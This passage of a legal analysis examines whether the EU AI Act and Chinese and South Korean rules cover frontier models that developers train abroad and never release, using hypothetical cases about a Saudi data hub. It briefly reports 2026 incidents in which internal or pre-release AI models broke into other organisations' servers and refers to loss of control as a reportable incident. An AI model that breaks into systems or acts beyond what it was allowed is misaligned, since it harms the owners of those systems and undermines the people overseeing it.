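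The law that applies to an activity often depends on where it happens, but it doesn't have to. *The Concept of Jurisdiction in International Law* (2014) explains that territory became central to jurisdiction only in the 17th century, as central governments grew stronger and maps improved. Before that, people were often subject to the law of the community they belonged to, wherever they were. A virtual hub would work a little like this, because the law would depend on where the customer came from.

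Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial centre in the United Arab Emirates, directly applies English common law. It has its own courts, where English precedents matter, but an office in the centre is not an office in England.

The Saudi draft also does not appear to transfer territory. According to Pinsent Masons, it says that nothing in the law should be read as prejudicing Saudi sovereignty, and the Council of Ministers could cancel the arrangement.

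The EU treaties determine where EU law applies by naming the member states and making special provision for certain other territories. Germany could not extend that area to a data hub in Riyadh through an agreement with Saudi Arabia. Using an AI system in the hub would therefore not count as use in the Union merely because German law applied there.

Saudi Arabia and Germany could try to get the same result by stating in their agreement that, within the hub, "in the Union" should be read as "in the hub". Abu Dhabi makes similar adjustments when it applies English statutes in its financial centre. If the agreement did this, a developer's own use of an AI system in the hub might count as putting it into service, but it still would not trigger the duties for general-purpose models. The summaries of the Saudi draft describe no such adjustment.

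### The same run in an ordinary data centre

Most of the gap exists even without a data zone. Suppose the California company trained its model in an ordinary Saudi data centre and never released it. Saudi law would apply in full, but it would not require the company to test the model for dangerous abilities. Neither would a foreign law that applies only once a model enters the market. The company could train the model this way in Amazon's new Saudi region without relying on the Hub Law.

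The zone would remove some of the remaining Saudi rules and make it harder for Saudi Arabia to add better ones. The second effect matters because the host state has an unusually simple basis for jurisdiction in that the training run is on its territory. It could require anyone who trained a model above a certain size there to test it, wherever the company was based and whether or not it had customers. But once Saudi Arabia had promised a guest country that the guest's law would govern an extended hub, it might have to renegotiate that agreement before applying such a rule there.

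This problem would be most serious in Case C, where the developer has no links to the EU or the US. Saudi Arabia would be well placed to regulate the run if it took place in an ordinary data centre, but in a hub, responsibility might lie with a country that has no AI law and no interest in writing one.

Other countries could still respond if the model caused harm. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the US, notes that states can claim jurisdiction over conduct that has substantial effects on their territory. France could therefore claim jurisdiction if a model in Riyadh broke into a server in Paris, whether or not the model was in a data zone. But France would be acting after the break-in, and the review warns that a government claiming jurisdiction over a data centre does not necessarily control it.

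Saudi Arabia could keep the Hub Law from widening the gap, because it would approve each virtual hub and negotiate each bilateral agreement. It could require developers to test their most capable models before using them, even if the foreign law did not.

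## Does the EU AI Act reach a model that is never sold in Europe?

The EU AI Act probably does not cover a model that its developer trains, keeps and uses entirely outside the EU. This is less certain if staff in the EU use the model, if its output goes there, or if the developer needs the model to make something it sells there. The Act does not expressly cover internal deployment, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle how broadly its general wording applies.

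### What Articles 2 and 3 cover

Article 2(1)(a) of the Act covers providers that place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service there, and providers that place general-purpose AI models on that market, wherever the providers are based. It therefore covers a model's provider only if they place the model on the market, which normally means supplying it to someone else. It also covers providers that put a system into service, which can include a company's own use.

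Point (b) covers deployers established or located in the EU. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. Point (c) covers providers and deployers outside the EU when "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". Both points apply only to AI systems, so a file of model weights alone falls outside them.

Several definitions in Article 3 depend on each other:

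- A provider (3(3)) develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. For a system, putting it into service is enough.
- Placing on the market (3(9)) is the first making available on the EU market.
- Making available (3(10)) is supplying a model or system for distribution or use on that market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays.
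- Putting into service (3(11)) is supplying a system for first use for its intended purpose, either directly to a deployer or "for own use in the Union".
- The definition of a general-purpose AI model (3(63)) leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

If the developer in Cases A to D uses its model only for research, the exception in Article 3(63) arguably means that the model is not a general-purpose AI model under the Act, however capable it is. The same model could become one as soon as the company starts selling access to it in the EU.

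### Who has to give notice before training ends?

The Act places its heaviest model duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced models. It presumes that a model is in this category if training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the run in Cases A to D took twelve times that much. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

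Under Article 52(1), they also have to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell providers to estimate total training compute before the large pretraining run starts. If the estimate is ready on the first day of a ten-week run and puts the model over the threshold, notice is due with eight weeks of training left.

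But only a provider must give this notice, and a developer becomes the provider of a model by placing it on the market. A developer training a new model has not yet done so. Read literally, the Act would require early notice only in unusual cases, such as further training of a model already on the market, and the words about learning that a model "will" pass the threshold would have little effect.

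The Commission addresses this by looking at the developer's plans. When the duties began in August 2025, it expected notification from companies that had trained, were training or were planning to train such a model "with a view to placing the model on the market". Its *General FAQ* likewise refers to models "to be placed on the EU market". In *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, Farrell (2026) also takes the Act to apply from pretraining if a company plans to release the model in the EU.

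Article 54 supports this reading. It requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint a representative there before placing a model on the market, so the Act sometimes uses "provider" for a company whose model is not yet on the market.

A test based on plans still leaves out a developer that never meant to sell in the EU. Suppose the California company trains its model for internal research and decides eight months later to offer it in France. It would presumably have to give notice when it made that decision, long after training ended. Outsiders would struggle to show that the company had decided earlier, and a company that wants to avoid giving early notice has a reason to delay the decision.

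### When a model's lifecycle begins

The Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with the large pretraining run. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks throughout the lifecycle, including before release.

The lifecycle determines how far back the duties go for a company that is a provider or is about to become one. It does not make a company a provider, so the Act does not automatically apply to every large pretraining run from its first day.

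The Commission's approach does cover some unreleased versions of released models. Under its guidelines, anything the same company later develops from a pretraining run is part of the same model, whatever the stage of development. Suppose a company sells one version of its model in Europe and keeps a stronger version, with more post-training and fewer safeguards, for its own engineers. On this view, both versions are one model that is on the market, so the duties to assess and reduce risks also cover the internal version.

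This could apply to several models in the 2026 break-ins. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and the pre-release version of Opus 4.7 became products. If Anthropic sold those products in the EU, the models' lifecycles probably included the incidents. OpenAI never intended to release its Internal Model 1, so the answer for that model would depend on whether it came from the same pretraining run as a model sold in the EU.

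Companies can sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, according to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025). The Code's definition of use includes use by the signatory itself.

This approach is in some tension with Article 2(8), which excludes early research, testing and development from the Act. Pretraining is development in any ordinary sense. The Commission could answer that Article 52 expressly provides for notice before training ends, and that a specific rule should prevail over a general exclusion. Pistillo considers it unclear whether Article 2(8) excludes every stage before deployment, from planning to post-training, or only some.

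### Internal processes and Recital 97

Recital 97 has two sentences about companies that use their own models.

If a provider builds its own model into its own system and makes that system available on the market or puts it into service, the model also counts as placed on the market, and the model duties apply. A company can therefore have duties for a model it doesn't supply to anyone.

Under the second sentence, the model duties do not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for supplying a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights.

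The Commission has turned this exemption into a positive rule. Its examples of placing a model on the market include using it for internal work that is "essential" to supplying others with a product or service, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. For instance, the Commission would treat a company as having placed an unreleased model on the market if the company used it to choose among job applicants in Dublin, because this affects the applicants' rights.

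The rule is harder to apply to products because neither the recital nor the guidelines define "essential". If an internal model writes most of the code for a chatbot sold in Europe, the company might argue that its engineers could have written the code without the model, but more slowly. A regulator might answer that the company could not have offered this chatbot at this price without the model. Both arguments are plausible, and the second would extend the rule to a large share of what AI companies do with their internal models.

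The Commission's reading of the exemption is also open to question, because an exemption for harmless internal use doesn't by itself show that all other internal use is market entry. A recital can help to interpret a legal rule but cannot override it, and Article 3 still requires supply on the EU market. The Commission accepts that its examples have to be consistent with Article 3 and that its guidelines are not binding. Still, it has said that it will base its enforcement on them, so a company that ignores the example is relying on being able to win in court.

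### Four routes to covering internal deployment

Pistillo, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, identifies four ways the Act could cover internal deployment, each of which requires a different link to the EU.

| Route | Provision | Link to the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Own use | Putting a system into service, Article 2(1)(a) | The developer uses the system in the EU |
| Business use | Placing a system on the market, Article 2(1)(a) | The developer makes the system available for business use on the EU market |
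| EU deployer | Article 2(1)(b) | An office or staff in the EU use the system |
| Output | Article 2(1)(c) | Someone uses the system's output in the EU |

The strongest basis for applying the Act is the company's own use of the model. If the California company lets engineers in Dublin use a coding agent that runs on servers in Riyadh, it has supplied a system for its own use, and the intended purpose is whatever the company built the agent to do. The main doubt is whether this use is "in the Union", which the Act does not define. The users' location seems a better test than the servers' location, because the users send the requests and act on the answers, and a company could otherwise escape the rule by renting servers abroad.

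The business-use route is the weakest. Pistillo points out that "commercial activity" need not mean a sale. The EU regulation on products linked to deforestation, for example, extends the phrase to goods for use in a trader's own business. If the AI Act used the phrase the same way, a company would place an internal tool on the market by giving it to staff in Dublin. Pistillo doubts that this reading fits the natural meaning of the words, and it would make the term "putting into service" largely redundant. The Blue Guide's general exception for goods that manufacturers make for their own use also counts against this reading.

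The Act can apply through an EU deployer's use of a model, even if the model is never supplied to anyone. Pistillo suggests that staff in the EU who use a foreign developer's internal coding agent could be deployers. The company is more naturally seen as the deployer, because employees work under its authority. If the company has an Irish office, both readings lead to much the same result.

The output route can apply even if nobody in the EU uses the system itself. Output includes predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. Pistillo gives the example of a foreign developer that automates its AI research abroad and shares the results with staff in the EU. Recital 22 limits this route to output "intended to be used in the Union", so an accidental leak would probably not qualify.

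### Does covering the system also cover the model?

All four routes concern systems, but the duties to evaluate a dangerous model and reduce its risks fall on the model's provider. The obvious objection is that Article 2(1)(a) mentions putting into service for systems but not for models, although the drafters could have included it for both.

Pistillo gives three answers. The first is to read "placing on the market" for models as broadly as the business-use route for systems, though he accepts that this may blur the line between the two terms. The second, which he finds more persuasive, is that developers rarely use bare weights, because a model needs tools, permissions and data access to do much work. Adding these creates a system, and if the developer puts that system into service, Recital 97 treats the model as placed on the market. Third, he argues that excluding internal models would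 be perverse, because the Act could then cover a weak, specialised internal system but not the company's most capable general-purpose model.

The argument about perverse results is weaker than it seems. Legislators who wanted to regulate a market might well have left internal research models alone, and Article 3(63) suggests that they did so deliberately. The argument from Recital 97 is better, but it works only if the developer puts the system into service, which for internal use means own use in the EU. Using only the system's output in the EU doesn't meet this condition, so if the system runs in Riyadh and only its results reach Dublin, the Act may apply to the system without triggering the duties for the model.

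The output and EU-deployer routes are less important than they look, because the Act's main duties for systems concern high-risk uses such as recruitment and law enforcement. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the July 2026 amendments postponed those duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An internal coding agent would not normally be high-risk, so a company using one could fall within the Act's scope but have very little to do.

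### Scientific research and product research

Even a system used in the EU may be exempt, because Article 2(6) excludes systems and models, "including their output", that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. A company that uses AI to do AI research might hope its system qualifies.

Pistillo thinks few companies would qualify for the Act's scientific research exemption. The developer must have built the system specifically for science and use it for nothing else. The internal OpenAI model that disproved the unit distance conjecture was doing pure mathematics, but it would qualify only if mathematics or other science were its sole purpose. A general-purpose model that both proves theorems and writes product code would not qualify.

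The Act distinguishes scientific from "product-oriented" research without defining either, so Pistillo borrows definitions from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research aims to develop a product or improve a process, and can take place in a pilot plant or at full scale.

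Scientific research on AI might include training a deliberately flawed model in a closed environment to see whether safety training removes the flaw, or building a small model to study how it computes its answers. Finding a way to train the next model on fewer chips would be product research. Most of the AI research that worries Stix and colleagues is product research, so the exemption would not cover it.

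The comparison with chemicals is imperfect. Scientific research can be done on an enormous scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider, where the paper announcing the discovery of the Higgs boson had about 3,000 authors. Under the GDPR, scientific research is a broader category that includes technological development and privately funded work. Purpose is also hard to determine, because a learning method that begins as basic research may be used in a product two years later. A developer could sincerely describe much of its work as science.

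The European Commission has received requests for more detail about the exemptions, particularly for pre-clinical research and medical products, according to its page on guidance planned for 2026. Those requests have little to do with whether a model designing its successor counts as scientific research.

Unlike Article 2(6), which concerns work done by a model, Article 2(8) concerns work done on one. It stops applying once the developer puts the system into service, which on Pistillo's reading can happen inside the company. It also doesn't cover real-world testing, so Anthropic's hacking tests, which the company meant to be closed simulations, would be hard to classify.

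### Applying the Act to Cases A to D

Across the four routes, whether the Act applies depends on where people use the model and its output, and on what the developer sells. Where the model was trained makes no difference.

| Case | Does the Act cover the system? | Do the model duties begin? |
|---|---|---|
| A: staff in San Francisco use the model | Probably not | Only if the use is essential to a product or service supplied in the EU, or affects rights there |
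| B: research results go to staff in the EU | Arguably, through its output | Probably not, with the same exceptions |
| C: internal use, no EU links | No | No |
| D: storage | No | No, unless the company planned to release the model in the EU or sells another version there |

In Case A, none of the routes applies if the company sells nothing in Europe. If it sells a chatbot there and its staff use the unreleased model to build and maintain that chatbot, the Commission's example of essential internal processes might apply. The code the model writes might also count as output used in the EU.

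Case B is almost exactly Pistillo's example of the output route. The argument that the Act applies is weaker if staff in the zone read the model's work and write their own report, because people in the EU are then using a human's output. The link to the EU is much clearer if an engineer in Munich uses a chip design that the model generated. If that engineer can send the model even one request, the own-use route also applies, and the model duties may apply with it. A company that wants to stay outside the Act therefore has a reason to block access from its European offices.

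The Act does not cover Case C as it stands. If the model broke into a server in Paris, someone might argue that its commands were output used in the EU, because they took effect there. But Recital 22 seems to require that the developer intended the output to be used in the EU, and this developer did not. French criminal law would be a more natural response to the break-in.

In Case D, if the company planned during training to release the model in the EU, the Commission would have expected notice before the run ended, even though the weights are now in storage. The company presumably stops being a provider if it drops the plan. If the stored weights are a version of a model on sale in the EU, the duty to protect them from theft would continue.

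### Access for selected partners only

Some models fall between internal use and public release. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave selected companies access through Project Glasswing, rather than releasing the model publicly, so that they could repair the flaws first. The companies included Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, according to the Brussels think tank CEPS (2026).

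Mythos Preview was not on general sale, but people outside Anthropic could use it, so it doesn't count as an unreleased model here. The AI Act applies when a developer, in the course of business, supplies a model to a single company for use on the EU market, even if that company pays nothing and signs a confidentiality agreement. A developer can keep a restricted release outside the Act only by keeping it out of the EU.

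Staying outside the Act is difficult with multinational partners. Suppose a US partner builds the model into a security tool that its staff in Frankfurt use. The Commission's guidelines treat the model as placed on the EU market once the partner puts the system into service there, and the original developer is normally the provider. The developer can avoid this by excluding the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". If the partner brings the model in anyway, the partner becomes the provider. Few partners would want duties for a model they didn't train, so such an exclusion might work quite well.

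In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS thought it unclear whether the Act would cover a model blocked in the EU but used to hack systems there. It also thought that, for Mythos at that stage, Anthropic could probably rely on the exclusion for research and testing before market entry. The second view seems generous to Anthropic, because Project Glasswing's partners were looking for flaws in software that people depend on, which is closer to using a finished tool than to testing an unfinished one.

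CEPS was more confident about the EU's position, arguing that existing law mostly covers such models because the systemic-risk rules apply to foreign developers that place a model on the European market. The rules do apply to those developers, but the dispute is over whether a model never sold in Europe has been placed on that market. CMS notes that the Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk, apparently without having evaluated it. Designation would move the model into the stricter category without placing it on the EU market.

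Even if the Act had clearly applied, Anthropic would not have needed permission to release Mythos. Farrell points out that the Act requires advance checks for some high-risk systems but no equivalent approval for general-purpose models, and recommends adding one. Such a rule would still depend on a model entering the EU market, so it would do little about models that never do.

### An unreleased model that trains one sold in Europe

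A developer can also keep its strongest model private and use it to train a weaker one for sale. In this process, called distillation, the weaker "student" model learns to imitate the answers of the private "teacher". Suppose the California company uses the model from the Saudi data zone as a teacher and sells the student in France. The student is clearly on the EU market, but whether the Act applies to the teacher depends on how the Commission counts computation and what it considers a separate model.

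Under the guidelines, the student's total includes the computation used to generate private training data, even for answers the company discards, but not the computation used to train the teacher. If the company uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train the student and 2 × 10^24 FLOP to have the teacher write examples, the total is 8 × 10^24 FLOP. This is just under the threshold, although the teacher's own training used twelve times the threshold. The Act's presumption of systemic risk would not apply to the student, so the Commission would have to rely on evidence about the student's capabilities. If the company had copied the teacher's weights into the student, the teacher's training computation would count toward the total.

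The best argument that the Act covers the teacher relies on the Commission's example of internal processes. The student is a product supplied to third parties, and using the teacher to produce examples looks essential to making it. On that view, the company has also placed the teacher on the market and has all the duties that apply to a model trained on 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The case for covering the teacher is at least as strong as for any other unreleased model without users in the EU.

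Article 3(63) excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market, and the company would argue that using a teacher model to develop a student model qualifies. But the exception fits a prototype better than a teacher regularly used to produce other models, and Recital 97 limits it to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. A court could decide either way.

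The Commission might also treat the teacher and the student as one model. Its guidelines use a broad notion of a model, partly because distillation makes it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. If the student is a later stage in the teacher's lifecycle, selling the student puts the teacher on the market. The rules on counting computation make this less certain, because they exclude the training of a "parent" model whether or not the parent and the student are the same model.

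The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, might at least learn about the teacher. Signatories of the Code have to submit a report on a model with systemic risk, outlining how they plan to develop it over the next six months, including by using other AI models. But the student in this example falls below the threshold, so the company might not have to submit one.

### Amendments and enforcement since August 2026

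The July 2026 amendments did not extend the AI Act to unreleased models. Article 2 still applies the Act to providers of general-purpose models only when they place those models on the market. The amendments delayed the high-risk rules and, according to the European Commission's AI Act help pages, gave the AI Office central oversight of AI systems built on general-purpose models. This should help when one company makes both the model and the system.

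On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties for these models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a company to reduce risks or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. This lets it examine a model headed for the EU market, but only if the developer is a provider. The evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

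On August 24, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The Hugging Face break-in had by then given the question of internal models some urgency. According to Gao, Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. Under the Commission's guidelines, the serious incidents that providers must report include cyberattacks related to a model. That duty could apply to GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI sold it in the EU, but it is much less clear whether it applies to Internal Model 1, which did most of the damage. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to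 assume that a model falls outside the Act just because it stays in-house.

On September 11 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that AI providers should get their advanced models under control and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". But Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission declined to say which model versions were available in the EU. As far as public reports show, by early December the Commission had not ruled on whether the Act covers Internal Model 1.

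Withdrawal and recall are also poor remedies for a model that has no customers. The Commission could order OpenAI to reduce the risks of Internal Model 1 only if OpenAI counted as the model's provider under the Act. It could put pressure on OpenAI by restricting a model the company does sell in Europe, but it would need grounds relating to that model.

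## Do Chinese and South Korean rules reach models that never serve the public?

Neither country's AI rules clearly cover a model that its developer trains abroad and never offers to anyone. China's rules on generative AI expressly exclude companies that keep the technology to themselves. South Korea's AI Basic Act has a compute threshold and, unlike the EU's AI Act, no exemption for research. The threshold applies only if the company supplies AI to others and, for work done abroad, only if that work affects Korea.

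### Services to the public in mainland China

China has no general AI law. Its regulators have written separate rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-generated content. Chinese scholars proposed a general law in 2024, but Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, thinks it is unlikely to be adopted.

China's Interim Measures on generative AI exclude companies, research institutions and other organisations that develop and use the technology but have not provided generative AI services to the mainland public. Under Article 2, which contains this exclusion, the Measures apply to the use of generative AI "to provide services to the public" in mainland China, where those services produce text, images, audio, video or other content. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued the Measures in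 July 2023. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has an English translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

The law firm Han Kun (2023) reads the Measures as excluding research and internal applications. A Chinese company could therefore have every employee use a model without having any obligations under the Measures. The EU's exemption for internal processes does not cover work that is essential to a product or affects people's rights, but the Chinese exclusion has no such limits.

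The Measures can also leave out a released model if it does not serve the public in mainland China, such as a chatbot that a Chinese developer sells only in Brazil.

An earlier draft covered anyone who "develops and uses" generative AI products to serve the public in China. PwC's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) notes that the final version dropped "develops". The change probably made little difference to unreleased models, because the draft also required a service to the public.

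PwC reads the final version as covering only companies that serve the public directly. But Article 22 includes services offered through programmable interfaces, so a company can be a provider without its own app. A release to a few chosen partners, like Anthropic's Project Glasswing, is harder to classify, because a handful of partners under contract are not obviously "the public". In the EU, supplying one company can be enough for the rules to apply.

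### Chinese duties during training

The Measures do contain rules about training. Article 7 requires providers to use data and foundation models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, obtain consent or have another legal basis for using personal information, and improve the quality of their training data. Article 19 requires them to explain their data and algorithms to inspectors.

But Article 22 defines a provider as someone who uses generative AI to provide services. A company that trains a model and later launches a chatbot must be able to show that its training data was lawful. The Measures don't impose this duty on a company that never launches a service.

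The Measures' focus on public services fits the drafters' concerns. Article 4 requires generative AI services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bans content such as incitement to separatism. Article 17 requires a security assessment for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. A model without a public audience can do little to spread banned content, influence public opinion or mobilise people. It could still break into another company's servers, but the Measures have no rules on testing models for that ability.

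China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, contains a new Article 20 on AI. The Library of Congress (2026) reports that the article commits the state to supporting AI research, training data resources and computing power. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*, the state will also strengthen monitoring and assessment of safety risks. Greenberg Traurig's *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* confirms that the amendments leave the obligations of network operators unchanged. Article 20 does not itself require developers to test anything, though regulators might later base testing rules on it.

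The amendments also extended the law to more conduct abroad. The law firm Greenberg Traurig thinks it may now cover sensitive data that a company collects in China and stores elsewhere. If so, a company that sent such data to Riyadh for a training run would have to consider Chinese law, whether or not it released the model. The law firm knew of no investigations or penalties against companies outside China.

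Two other sets of Chinese rules can apply before release. The Personal Information Protection Law governs the handling of personal information in China, including its use in training models. The trial rules on ethics review in science and technology, in force since December 2023, require an ethics committee to review some research. Outside experts must also carry out a second review of certain projects, including the development of algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and of highly autonomous decision systems for situations that pose safety or health risks.

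Ethics review is the closest Chinese law comes to regulating an unreleased model for what it might do, because the review takes place before the research. But whether the review applies depends on the subject of the research, not on the model's size or abilities, and an internal coding model might not be on the list of covered subjects. It is also unclear whether a Chinese company would need a review for a training run in Saudi Arabia.

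### South Korea's threshold of 10^26 FLOP

South Korea's AI Basic Act, also translated as the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (CSET, 2025), took effect on January 22, 2026. Article 32 applies to AI systems whose cumulative training computation reaches a level set by presidential decree. An "AI business operator" must identify, assess and reduce the system's risks throughout its lifecycle, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety accidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

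The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and adds two more tests. The system must use state-of-the-art technology, and its risks must be able to broadly and significantly affect human life, physical safety or fundamental rights. Eichen explains in *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* that a system must meet all three criteria. When Park wrote in early 2026, no Korean model had reached the threshold, and estimates suggested that only a few American models had.

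The ministry's guidelines are not binding, but following them would be demanding. Developers would have to update their risk assessments every quarter, have a group independent of the development team carry them out, and report any serious incident to the ministry within 24 hours of learning about it. Eichen lists loss of control as an example of such an incident, which fits the 2026 break-ins well.

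Article 32 refers to accumulated computation, whereas California's SB 53 also counts computation the developer intends to use. If the run in Cases A to D takes ten weeks at a steady pace, it reaches 10^26 FLOP a little after the eighth week. On a literal reading, the Korean threshold would have no effect until then.

### Who counts as an AI business operator?

The South Korean Act recognises two kinds of operator. An AI developer "develops and provides" AI, and an AI-using operator provides products or services based on a developer's AI. A company that trains a model but provides nothing fits neither definition. The EU AI Act's definition of a provider has much the same problem.

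The Korean ministry has further narrowed the category of AI-using operator. According to Park, its guideline excludes companies that use AI internally to develop their own products and companies that offer others only the results of using AI.

South Korea's Act exempts defence and national security. ECIPE's *Korea's New AI Law* notes that, unlike the EU AI Act, it doesn't exempt scientific research or testing before market entry. This makes little difference to a company with no AI product, because the words "and provides" in the Act already exclude it.

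A company that sells a chatbot in Seoul and keeps a stronger model in-house arguably owes safety duties for the internal model too, if that model is above the threshold. The Act's duties on transparency and high-impact AI (systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and health care) apply when an operator provides a product or service, or intends to. Article 32 requires an operator to ensure the safety of a system above the threshold, without that condition.

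The September 2025 draft of the decree supports this reading. It waived the transparency duties for systems a company uses only for internal business, and Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* (2025) lists no similar waiver for the safety duties. The waiver would also have been unnecessary if the Act never applied to internal systems.

The wording of Article 32 favours the broader reading, but the ministry, which enforces the Act, could decide that operators owe safety duties only for the AI they provide. Park describes the ministry's main strategy in writing the detailed rules as shrinking the Act's scope.

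### Why the compute threshold does not settle Case C

Article 4(1) applies the Act to conduct abroad if it affects the Korean market or users in Korea. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table* (2025) summarises the clause as requiring this effect for activities inside Korea too. NYCU, a university in Taiwan, describes the effect as a condition only for activities abroad. NYCU's reading is more natural, because a state doesn't normally need a special reason to regulate what happens on its own territory.

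The table compares two versions of the developer in Case C, which has no links to the EU or the US. One has no business in South Korea either. The other is based in Seoul, and its staff use the model there.

| Condition | Case C | Developer based in Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| The company supplies AI to others | No | Only if it has another AI product |
| Its conduct abroad affects the Korean market or users | No | Not needed for use in Seoul |
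| Training reached 10^26 FLOP | Yes | Yes |
| The system uses state-of-the-art technology | Probably | Probably |
| Its risks could have broad and significant effects | Possibly | Possibly |

The developer in Case C passes the compute test, but it would have no duties under the Act even if it had used ten times as much computation, because nothing connects the model to Korea.

The developer in Seoul has that connection. If it also sells AI products, Article 32 arguably covers the unreleased model. If it only does research, the Act probably does not apply, even though its staff use a very powerful model there.

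China's Interim Measures do not apply in Case C because the developer offers nothing to the mainland public. They still would not apply if the company moved to Hangzhou, because they exclude Chinese companies that develop and use generative AI without offering it to the public. The ethics and personal information rules might apply to the work it does in China. In a Saudi hub operating under Chinese law, the Measures would apply with the same exclusion.

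### Effects without a service

An effects test can cover conduct that a test based on public services misses. Suppose a foreign investment fund uses its own unreleased model to trade shares in Seoul, and the trades move prices. The fund offers no AI service, but it has plausibly affected the Korean market. If the fund also sold AI tools, South Korea's Act might cover its internal model. China's Interim Measures would still not apply if the same thing happened in Shanghai.

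South Korea's competition law has a clause similar to the one in the AI Basic Act. In 2014 the country's Supreme Court limited the competition clause to effects that are direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable. If courts read the AI Basic Act the same way, a slight or accidental effect would not be enough for the Act to apply.

Suppose the model in Case C broke into a company's servers in Seoul. The Act defines users as those who receive AI products or services, so the victim would not be a user. The ministry would have to argue that the break-in affected the Korean market, which would be easier if the break-in shut down a bank than if it exposed one company's test data. Even then, the Act would cover the developer only if it were an AI business operator. Park also criticises the Act's focus on users, because AI can affect people whether or not they have a contract.

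Timing is a bigger problem, because a training run in Riyadh has no obvious effect in Korea while it is happening. If the ministry has to wait for an effect, the duty to assess risks begins after the harm it was meant to prevent. Eichen describes the Act as covering foreign companies whose systems "may affect" users in Korea, which would allow earlier action. But it would be hard to show that a model might affect Korean users if its developer had no plans to offer it to them.

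### Do domestic companies face stricter rules?

China's Interim Measures and South Korea's AI Basic Act treat a training run abroad the same way whether the company is domestic or foreign. The Chinese rules depend on whether the public in mainland China receives a service, and the Korean clause on conduct abroad depends on effects in Korea.

In practice, a Korean company is more likely than a foreign one to do something in Korea that the Act can cover without an effects test. Its engineers might write the training code in Seoul, give instructions to the data centre from there and later use the model at their desks. But a foreign company with a similar office in Seoul would be in much the same position.

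The clearest difference for foreign companies is that an operator with no address or office in South Korea must name a local representative if it meets any one of several conditions. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* lists the main ones: total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year, AI service revenue of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million), or an average of at least a million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the year. A past fine under the Act can also be enough.

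The duty to name a domestic representative falls only on AI business operators to which the Act already applies. A company could meet the total revenue condition without any Korean customers, since the condition doesn't mention Korea, but that alone would not create the duty. The developer in Case C would therefore not have to name a representative, however large it was.

Chinese regulators also have different responses to violations by foreign companies. They can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend the service if it is domestic. Article 20 of the Interim Measures provides for "technical measures" against a service from abroad, such as blocking it, which has no effect on a model that nobody in China can use.

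### Fines and the grace period

South Korea has delayed fines for at least a year from January 2026. During this period, the ministry investigates only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* also lists national damage, which might include a serious cyberattack. Eichen says the ministry can still issue corrective orders.

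Amendments that took effect in January and July 2026 mainly concern matters such as support for AI specialists and public-sector use of AI, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). A presidential council has called for changes to how the Act divides duties among companies. Those changes could clarify whether a developer has to provide AI to count as an operator.

Even after the grace period, the penalties will be small. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Chambers lists three grounds for a fine: failing to tell users about AI, failing to name a local representative and disobeying a corrective order. A company that ignored the safety duties for its largest model would therefore be fined only if the ministry found out and ordered it to comply, and the company refused.

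## Do California's and New York's laws cover unreleased models trained abroad?

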